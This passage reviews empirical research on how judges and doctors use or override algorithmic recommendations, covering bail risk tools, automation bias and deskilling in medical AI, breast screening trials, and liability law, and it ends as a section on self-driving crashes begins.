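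| | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Judge set cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge set cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |

The judge agreed with the tool 70% of the time without seeing its recommendation, presumably because both used many of the same facts. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by less than six percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give 70% as the rate at which judges followed the recommendation when they had it. Seeing the recommendation changed who got cash bail but hardly changed how many people got it.

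An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect. It found some signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom the tool rated risky, but no substantial effect on racial differences.

The trial may have underestimated the score's influence. The same judge decided cases with and without the score, so she could have learned which kinds of defendants received high risk scores and applied that knowledge when the score was hidden. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) show in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that trials which randomise case by case can give misleading results when people adapt to a tool. Of the 274 trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with this problem. The Dane County researchers tested for carry-over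 between cases and found none, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect it.

In the mid-Atlantic city, judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained about 12% of the defendants the tool recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Per 1,000 defendants, that is about 100 overrides towards detention and 86 towards release. Some of the defendants detained against the recommendation were in jail only because they could not pay bail, so the judge may not have intended to detain them. The recommendation still had an effect. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention, although defendants just on either side of that point had similar scores.

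### Outcomes seen only for people who were released

To find out whether overrides improve decisions, researchers need to know which recommendations were wrong. If a judge releases a defendant against the tool's advice, researchers can later check whether he came to court. But if the judge jails a defendant the tool would have released, they can't observe whether he would have come. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it means the data needed for the joint accuracy formula are missing for the people judges detained.

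One shortcut is to assume that people in jail would have behaved like released people with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac used this assumption to estimate that, if Virginia's judges had always followed the tool's advice, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but slightly more would have reoffended. The assumption is sound only if judges have no useful information beyond the score. Suppose two men have the same score and a judge jails one because he has threatened a witness. The other man's good behaviour after release is weak evidence of what the first would have done.

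The Dane County trial avoids this assumption by randomly assigning defendants to a group where the judge sees the score or a group where she doesn't. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge gives 750 defendants signature bonds, and 150 of them commit a new crime. With the score, she gives 740 signature bonds, and 140 of those defendants commit a new crime. Nobody knows how many of the remaining defendants would have offended on a signature bond. But because assignment was random, the total number of would-be offenders should be about the same in both groups. If the group with the score has 10 fewer would-be offenders on signature bonds, it must have 10 more on cash bail. The judge set cash bail for 10 more people in that group, so the number who got it unnecessarily is the same. The score therefore prevented 10 mistakes, even though the total number of mistakes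 in each group is unknown.

More generally, the change in the number of mistakes equals twice the change in offences among people with signature bonds, plus the change in the number of people given cash bail. In the example, that is 2 × (−10) + 10 = −10. The calculation requires that seeing the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, so defendants were not told whether she had seen it. The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues can only calculate a range for the error rate it would have had.

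Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided from October 2016 to March 2020, without such a trial to draw on. Which judge a defendant got depended largely on who was on duty, so the judges saw similar mixes of defendants. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among her defendants would show how often defendants in general misbehave. Few judges come close to that, so the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They did the same for groups of defendants below various score cut-offs to estimate how much misconduct there would be if the algorithm decided whom to release.

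They then compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the 85% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. A judge who prefers to release more people is therefore not counted as making worse predictions. The method depends on the trend continuing in a roughly straight line where there are few judges to observe, but the researchers got similar results when they extended the trend in several other ways.

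### Whether overrides improve decisions

In Dane County, showing the judge the score changed some of her decisions but did not significantly change her error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. These are interim results that Ben-Michael and colleagues use to illustrate their method, and a small benefit or harm may still appear in the full data. They also found that always following the tool would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions did.

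The results for judges were much worse in the mid-Atlantic city. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges there did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. Of every 1,000 defendants, 830 are released, so about 20 more miss court or are arrested again. The 90% estimate also appears in the version of the study published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

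One of the researchers' more surprising conclusions is that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate, from 15.9% among the people whom the judges released to an estimated 14.7%. This is true per person released, but the total would rise from about 132 people per 1,000 defendants to 147, because more people would be free to misbehave. The gap between the two rates is also only slightly larger than the standard error of the 14.7% estimate, which is one percentage point.

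The tool was too harsh in Wisconsin but better than most judges in the other city. These results probably differ partly because the two studies measured different things. In Wisconsin, the tool recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the judge set it for about 25%, and the researchers counted the extra cases against the tool. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested only whether the algorithm was better at picking which defendants to release. An algorithm can be good at ranking defendants by risk and still have its threshold in the wrong place. In that case, the court should move the threshold instead of relying on judges to correct it one case at a time.

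The city's procedure also gives judges little chance to use their own knowledge, because they usually decide before hearing from the defendant. Judges elsewhere who question defendants properly may do better, though they may also be swayed by how defendants look or speak.

About 10% of the city's judges did better than the algorithm, and they generally treated White and non-White defendants more equally. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants with similar scores. The difference seems to come from how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct, and too little to warnings that an officer had added to the report. They also became stricter with low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a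 survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

A court could identify its better judges more easily from their past performance than from their CVs. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. Experience, gender, political party and having a law degree made no significant difference, although former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

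Overrides are harder to evaluate in sentencing than in bail decisions, because a sentencing judge may have good reasons to depart from a correct prediction. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges were more lenient than the tool advised towards some defendants because of their age, job or marital status. Young people are more likely to reoffend, but a judge may still consider them less to blame. The law in the mid-Atlantic city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is fairer to evaluate them on how well they predict it.

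Some departures disadvantage Black defendants in ways that are hard to defend. In Virginia, departures led to longer sentences for Black defendants. In Kentucky, Albright's earlier paper *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a Black defendant than for a White one with a similar score. Bail decisions can therefore differ by race even when the tool makes the same recommendation for everyone with the same score, depending on when judges override it.

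### Whether courts are free of automation bias

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessment tools have had modest effects at most, and that the evidence does not suggest judges rely on them too much. They add that the fading effect in Virginia should ease fears of automation bias. Their review draws on several disciplines but is not exhaustive. They note that the best studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States.

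The evidence rules out wholesale deference in the courts studied, where judges released more than half of the people whom a tool recommended detaining. But a high override rate does not rule out automation bias, since a judge may reject many good recommendations and still accept some bad ones. Researchers can't easily tell how often that happens because so many outcomes are unknown.

Judges also seem to give recommendations more weight than the information in them justifies. Kentucky's judges became more lenient when they received a recommendation along with a prediction they already had. In the mid-Atlantic city, a one-step difference in score had a large effect on release when it changed the recommendation. Neither finding proves automation bias, since some of the changed decisions may have been improvements, but both suggest that judges do not treat the tool merely as one more source of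 facts. Courts show little sign of routine deference, but the evidence does not rule out automation bias.

A score may also change how much risk matters to judges who do not follow it. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court. She might normally release him because he would lose his job if jailed. If the first page of his file is about risk, she may give that same risk more weight and his job less, and detain him even though the tool recommended release. The court would record this as an override, so nobody would suspect that the tool had influenced her.

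Ben Green and Yiling Chen have tested this with members of the public. In their 2019 experiment, people who saw an algorithm's prediction made more accurate predictions than people who did not, but were still less accurate than the algorithm alone. The advice also had different effects for Black and White defendants whom the tool rated as high risk. In a later experiment, Green and Chen also studied people's decisions. Participants who saw a risk score became more sensitive to increases in risk when deciding whom to detain, so the score changed how they balanced risk against other aims. Judges have more training and experience, and nobody has shown that they react the same way. But a study that only counts how often judges follow a score would not detect such an effect.

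### Why judges may differ from office staff

Judges are freer to disagree with an algorithm than the insurance coordinators and bank advisers in the earlier cases. No manager sets them a target for agreeing with it or tells them to refuse every case it marks with a red light. *Judging Risk*, a study of risk assessment in sentencing, found that judges varied widely in how they used the tools and disagreed about whether to use them at all.

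In the mid-Atlantic city, the judges can be roughly compared with pretrial services officers. The officers can also recommend departing from the algorithm, but only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. The judges, who need nobody's approval, departed from the algorithm more than twice as often, sometimes toward detention and sometimes toward release.

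A judge's status may matter too. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) points out that a score which misrepresents a defendant's risk can damage the legitimacy of the official who uses it. People expect judges to use their own judgment, so a judge who seems to be just repeating a score has more legitimacy to lose than a clerk does. Judges also see facts that the algorithm lacks, which gives them a reason to depart from its score, though most of the city's judges used those facts badly.

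A defendant who spends weeks in jail unnecessarily can ask a court to review his bail, but he usually can't recover damages from the judge, because American judges are generally immune from such claims over their judicial decisions. A judge's "liability" for mistakes, as Albright uses the term, is therefore closer to blame than to a legal duty to pay.

Judges are blamed more for mistaken releases than for mistaken detentions. A judge's name may appear in the news if she releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody can prove that someone she jailed would have behaved well. A recommendation to release gives her some protection from blame if she follows it, while a recommendation to detain makes release harder to defend.

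*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Public scrutiny made these judges follow the algorithm more often, but misconduct rates changed little, so their decisions were not noticeably more accurate.

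## Doctors who diagnose with AI: errors followed and skills lost

A biopsy, a later scan or a panel of specialists can usually show whether a doctor was right to reject an algorithm's advice, whereas nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Researchers studying doctors can therefore run experiments in which they know which recommendations were wrong.

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output before anyone acts on it, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, cautions that this assumes people are effective and consistent reviewers, which is not always true. In experiments, doctors have often accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice.

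### Wrong advice on mammograms, tissue and heart sounds

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a grade for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

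| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct over all 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column combines the two rates for 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%, and only the very experienced group did better, by about a point. The inexperienced radiologists departed from about a fifth of the system's right suggestions and corrected only about a fifth of its wrong ones. They were not following it blindly, but their overrides did little to separate good advice from bad.

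These percentages do not apply directly to hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how they use a real product. A system that was wrong on 30% of images would probably not stay in use for long. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every image, so the experiment does not show how they would have performed without one.

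Experience helped more in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, and on some scans the AI system had marked a harmless feature as one. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with the false marks. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. With so few readers, one specialist who was unusually resistant to the AI's suggestions could account for much of the difference between the groups.

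In the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI system's estimates. In each round they had a time limit for half the images. The AI made them more accurate overall, but its bad advice also led them to change correct first answers, at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other specialties found rates between 6% and 11%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

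Some of the reversals in the 7% figure may be ordinary inconsistency. Pathologists do not always give the same estimate when they see an image twice, and no group repeated the task without AI after the two-week gap.

The study also looked for anchoring. A common way to measure it is to divide how far a person moved from their first estimate by how far the advice was from it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

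A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Using a related statistical model, the researchers found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate did, and that its influence grew under time pressure. They call this anchoring bias, but averaging two independent, equally good estimates is sensible and gives a weight of exactly 0.5. A weight near one half shows that the advice had influence. That influence becomes a problem when experts give bad advice the same weight as good advice.

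Experts who had more experience or felt confident working alone relied less on the system, while those who felt confident while using it relied on it more. A doctor's confidence when using the software is therefore a poor sign that she has checked its answer.

All these studies used advice of fairly steady quality. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised experiment published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, tested what happens when a system breaks down. Neely (2026) reports its main results in a commentary, *A human in the loop is not a control*. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with the help of AI while the researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had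 got worse, though 37.5% said so when asked directly.

Every suggestion in the last block was wrong, so accuracy of 58% means that the physicians rejected the advice more than half the time. They did better than even the most experienced radiologists did with wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment. Yet most of the physicians did not report that the system had deteriorated. A physician can disagree with many recommendations and attribute each disagreement to a difficult case. As with biased shortlists in hiring, the pattern is easier to see when many cases are reviewed together.

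One group had to form its own view before seeing the AI's answer, which has reduced over-reliance in some tests outside medicine. It did not improve performance in this study. In the last block, the group that judged first was right 52% of the time, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Chance may explain part of that gap, since only 48 physicians were divided between the two groups, so the result is better evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm. Neely also notes that the study tested a single skill in a laboratory, that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that systems in practice rarely fail so abruptly.

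### Good advice that doctors do not use

Radiologists can also give an accurate system too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's estimated probability for each disease and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The system alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, so there was a lot to gain from using its estimates.

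Seeing the patient's clinical history improved radiologists' diagnoses, but seeing the AI predictions did not on average. They made radiologists more accurate when the predicted probability of disease was very high or very low, and less accurate when it was in between. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists giving the predictions too little weight compared with their own information, and treating them as independent evidence even though both were based on the same image.

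Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 50%. The software then reports a raised probability because of the same shadow. If its report were independent evidence, and four times as likely when a patient has pneumonia as when they don't, she should raise her estimate to 80%. If the report adds nothing to what she has already seen, she should stay at 50%. Even a radiologist who generally distrusts the software can count the same shadow twice.

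Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can be kept from making these mistakes, a hospital should give most cases either to the software alone or to a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist with the software's advice. This is hard to reconcile with the usual promise of human review. Dividing cases this way also requires knowing in advance which ones the software handles well.

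*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* compared how five cardiologists diagnosed a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve with and without an AI system. Working alone, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases among 200 ultrasound recordings. The system gave every severe case a high probability, yet the cardiologists' rate of misdiagnosis improved only slightly when they used it, although they read faster and more consistently. Most errors involved a form of the disease in which one of the usual measurements looks less alarming, and these errors persisted with the system's help.

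### Why AI did well in Swedish breast screening

The largest trial of AI in the field had a much better result. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. Each radiologist reads hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to this standard double reading or to reading supported by AI.

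In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection figures in the first row of the table come from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

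| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of the last round. A fall in interval cancers would suggest that a programme is finding dangerous cancers earlier, whereas a rise in the number of cancers found by screening could come simply from picking up harmless ones. Here the difference in interval cancers was small, with a plausible range from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI support if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they narrowly did. AI support also cut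 the number of readings by 44%.

This result does not contradict the mammography experiment, because the trial compared two whole screening processes and did not measure how often a radiologist followed a wrong mark or score. Some radiologists in the AI group may well have done so, and the software's help with other cancers may have more than offset their errors.

The design of the task probably explains much of the difference. In the experiment, the radiologists received a finished answer for every image, and nearly a third of the answers were wrong. In MASAI, the software mainly determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram. Every mammogram still got one reader, and those most likely to show cancer got two.

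The weak point of such triage is the group of examinations with lower scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied the version of the software that MASAI used to past examinations from the Norwegian screening programme. It gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found. Under MASAI's rule, the other 13% or so would have had only one reader, who would know from being the only reader that the software had rated the risk as lower. If she read less carefully as a result, there would be no second reader to catch what she missed. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of these cancers, which would leave fewer of them to a single reader but may also give her even less reason to expect cancer.

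A second reader helps most when the two readers make their mistakes independently. If each reader misses 20% of cancers and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. But if the second reader sees the first one's verdict, accepts it in half of the cases the first reader missed, and judges the other half independently, both will miss 12%. Real readers are never fully independent, because some tumours are hard for anyone to see, but showing one reader the other's answer makes them miss more of the same cancers.

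ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, protected this independence. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the software's score was above a set threshold, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This combination did better than ordinary double reading. The software could add cases for discussion but could not cause a radiologist to withdraw a suspicion she had already recorded.

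That may also help explain why judging first had so little effect in the heart-sound experiment. The physician who judged first also gave the final answer after seeing the AI's, so she could abandon a correct first impression. In ScreenTrustCAD, the first judgement still counted after the software produced its result. Nobody has compared the two arrangements on the same images.

### Polish and Norwegian studies of lost skill

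All these designs depend on doctors who can find a cancer that the software has missed. Colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, is a good test of whether working with AI weakens that ability. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and clinics track the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one. AI systems draw a box around a suspected growth on the screen. In 44 randomised trials, doctors found an adenoma in 44.7% of examinations with such a system and 36.7% without.

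*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors performed without AI after their centres had introduced it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then did some examinations with it and some without. The study compares the 795 examinations from the three months before with the 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a plausible range for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

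*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist's review of the study, raises several objections. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, the patients in the two periods differed, and it is unclear whether all the unaided examinations in the second period were chosen at random. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. Detection rates were also well below the 35% target for American doctors throughout, so the result may not apply to clinics that start with higher rates.

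One difference between the patients strengthens the finding. Men, who are more likely to have adenomas, made up 38% of the first group and 45% of the second, which should have raised the detection rate. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the researchers still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower once AI was introduced.

Workload is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Tired or hurried doctors might find less with or without AI. Osmani also doubts that someone with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Researchers have found that people's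 eyes move less across the screen when AI is marking growths. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's mark might keep looking less widely without it.

Budzyń and colleagues were surprised that the fall was greater in centres with higher starting rates, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. This could mean that skilled doctors had more skill to lose. It could also be partly statistical, since a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do less well in the next three.

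A Norwegian trial reached a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They counted examinations in which a doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more, whether or not it was an adenoma.

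| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more while they had AI. Their detection rate afterwards was not reliably different from their rate before AI once the researchers had adjusted for differences between the patients, so using the system seems not to have taught them much or harmed their skills. The experienced doctors' rates did not change significantly. Of the 13 doctors, six did worse after AI than before it, five did better and two stayed about the same.

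Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains why their results differ from the Polish study's. The Polish doctors did examinations both with and without AI in the same weeks, while the Norwegians stopped using it altogether for the last phase. A habit of waiting for the software's box to appear might fade once the software is gone for good. If so, the loss of skill is real but temporary, and it would matter most in clinics where the software is available only on some days.

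The size of the growths may matter too. The Norwegian trial counted only those of at least 5 millimetres. In Poland, the doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination both before and after AI was introduced. If AI mainly makes doctors worse at spotting small growths, the loss would show up in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian trial. Most small growths never become cancer, so such a loss would be less serious than the six-point fall suggests.

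The Norwegian trial does not rule out a substantial loss either. For the experienced doctors, its results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. A three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, also found that unaided detection did not decline after a clinic introduced AI, but doctors may have improved with time. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems right.

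A better study would need doctors who never used AI. Wang and Baiocchi define the skilling effect as the difference between people who have just lost an algorithm's help and people who never had it. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study included people who never had it, so neither can separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed over time. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that randomly varies when each person starts and stops using the tool, and includes some people who always have it and some who never do.

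If deskilling is real, it would also affect the trials that showed AI's benefits. Those trials compared examinations with and without AI, sometimes by the same doctors. If using AI had made the doctors worse at detection without it, part of the eight-point gain would come from a weaker comparison group. Zhou thinks this is hard to establish without examining each trial's design.

### What a weaker reviewer can no longer catch

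A clinic may find more cancers with AI even as its doctors get worse, and so not notice the decline. Suppose 100 patients have adenomas and the software marks 80 of them. A doctor who finds half of the remaining 20 brings the total to 90. If she loses some skill and finds only 30% of them, the total is 86, still far more than she found alone before the clinic bought the software. A manager who looks only at the total would miss that her contribution has fallen from 10 patients to 6. If the software then fails, perhaps because the clinic has bought a new camera that it handles badly, the clinic has to rely on her weakened skill.

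This is the irony of automation that Bainbridge described, since the software finds the growths first and doctors lose practice at finding them. Telling doctors to stay alert can't solve this, because a fully alert doctor may still have lost the habit of searching every fold of the bowel. The Polish centres could see a possible problem only because they kept doing some examinations without AI.

Allan Tucker, a professor of AI whom Science Media Centre España also quotes, puts the opposing view as "who cares if more cancer is identified". A patient today may well be better off with software and a slightly less skilled doctor than with a more skilled doctor alone. But a clinic that accepts this loss of skill can no longer count on the doctor as an independent check, and an error in the software would then affect every clinic that uses it.

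### Mock jurors and the radiologist who disagrees

Tucker adds that a doctor might also follow AI because agreeing feels less risky than overruling it and having to defend that choice if it turns out to be wrong. This fear has some basis in how people judge malpractice cases.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to imagine they were jurors in a patient's lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

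| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also found nothing | 50% | 64% |
| AI found the problem and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Participants had much less sympathy for her when she had rejected a correct warning from the software. When the software had made the same mistake, their sympathy was not clearly different from when she had used no software. They tended to be more lenient when they also learned how often the system was wrong. A juror who knows that most of a system's warnings are false can understand why a radiologist might ignore one.

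In an earlier experiment on treatment, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a case in which a drug dose harmed a patient (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). When AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice less harshly than one who rejected it. When AI had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting it and giving the standard one did not protect the doctor in the same way. These results suggest that agreeing with AI helps a doctor most when the advice is conventional.

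Unlike jurors in a trial, participants in both experiments read a short description alone, with no expert witnesses, no judge and no other jurors to argue with. Most malpractice claims also end before a verdict, but lawyers settle them partly by guessing what a jury would do, and doctors may act on what they expect a jury to think.

Fear of a lawsuit affects some decisions more than others. If a radiologist follows a false alarm, the patient has another scan and perhaps a biopsy, which usually show that nothing is wrong. But the patient may die if the radiologist rejects a true alarm, and the software's warning will be in the file. Suppose 20 warnings look false to her, but one is correct. Calling back all 20 patients protects her from the lawsuit, but 19 of them have unnecessary tests. Each callback is defensible, but by making all of them she is in effect obeying every warning.

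In MASAI, AI support did not lead to more false alarms. This Swedish result may not hold in countries where doctors face more lawsuits. Sweden compensates injured patients through an insurance scheme that does not require them to prove negligence, so radiologists there have less reason to fear being sued than their American colleagues do.

### How malpractice law treats doctor, hospital and maker

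Under malpractice law in the United States, doctors who use AI must meet the usual standard for professional negligence, the care of a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty. They are not required to follow the AI. A radiologist is not negligent merely because she disagreed with a warning that turned out to be correct, as long as a competent colleague might have read the image the same way. But if she misses an obvious tumour, she can't excuse herself by saying that the software missed it too.

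Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this standard makes it safest for doctors to use AI to confirm conventional care. A doctor who follows unusual AI advice and harms the patient is exposed to liability, even if the advice was reasonable on the evidence. The incentive could reverse as AI spreads. Once most competent radiologists use a certain program, a patient may claim that it was careless to work without it or to ignore it without a good reason.

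A hospital can be liable both for its doctors' negligence and for its own. Its vicarious liability covers doctors it employs, and sometimes independent doctors whom patients reasonably take to be its staff. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, a clinical review, mentions deploying untested tools, training staff badly and failing to oversee AI-driven decisions as ways a hospital can itself be negligent. The deskilling studies could become relevant here, because a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the software's errors but never checks whether they still can would struggle to show that its oversight was adequate.

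Suing the maker is harder in the United States. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product under product liability law. A maker can also argue that it warned the doctor about the program's limits and that the doctor was responsible for passing on the warning or acting on it. Federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices approved through the regulator's strictest process, but most medical AI reaches the market by a quicker route that usually doesn't give this protection. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha (2024) found few court decisions about injuries from such software. They also note that a maker's contract with a hospital may shift the cost of claims to the hospital.

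The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes claims against manufacturers easier. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. A court may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Doctors and hospitals remain subject to each country's rules on medical negligence.

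If the maker of an algorithm is solely liable for harm, the user has no financial reason to put effort into her own judgement, according to an economic model by Obidzinski and Oytana (2022), in *Advisory algorithms and liability rules*. In the model, the maker decides how good to make the algorithm, and the user, who receives its prediction, decides whether to make that effort. Holding the maker solely liable does improve quality when the user overestimates the algorithm. If she alone is liable, the maker has too little reason to improve it. For example, if a program is wrong in 5% of cases but doctors believe it is wrong in 1%, they will not pay much more for a program that really is wrong in 1%.

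Obidzinski and Oytana find that sharing liability can keep the user thinking while giving the maker some reason to improve the algorithm. Making the maker liable only if the algorithm falls below a set standard of quality generally works better. In their model, the user's effort goes into judging what is best for a particular patient, such as whether she would benefit from intensive treatment, and not into checking whether the algorithm has missed a tumour. Doctors also have reasons other than money to care about their patients. But the model does show that when liability stays with the doctor, as it still does in practice under much of American law, a maker can sell a mediocre program to doctors who trust it too much and let them pay for its mistakes.

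## Safety drivers and driver assistance: how fault was divided

Most malpractice claims end before a verdict, so it is hard to see how blame is divided among the doctor, hospital and software maker. Two American car crashes left a much fuller record. In both, software was steering and a person was supposed to be watching the road. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the employee in the driver's seat was convicted of a crime. In 2019, a Tesla killed a young woman in Key Largo, Florida, and a jury divided the fault between the driver and the company.

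### One operator instead of two

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat of a modified Volvo that was driving itself around an 11.2-mile test loop. The federal National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists her duties. She had to monitor the road and the driving system, keep her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake, take over in an emergency, and record unusual events on a tablet. She was what Baum and Laux call a switch, because the car kept going unless she stopped it.

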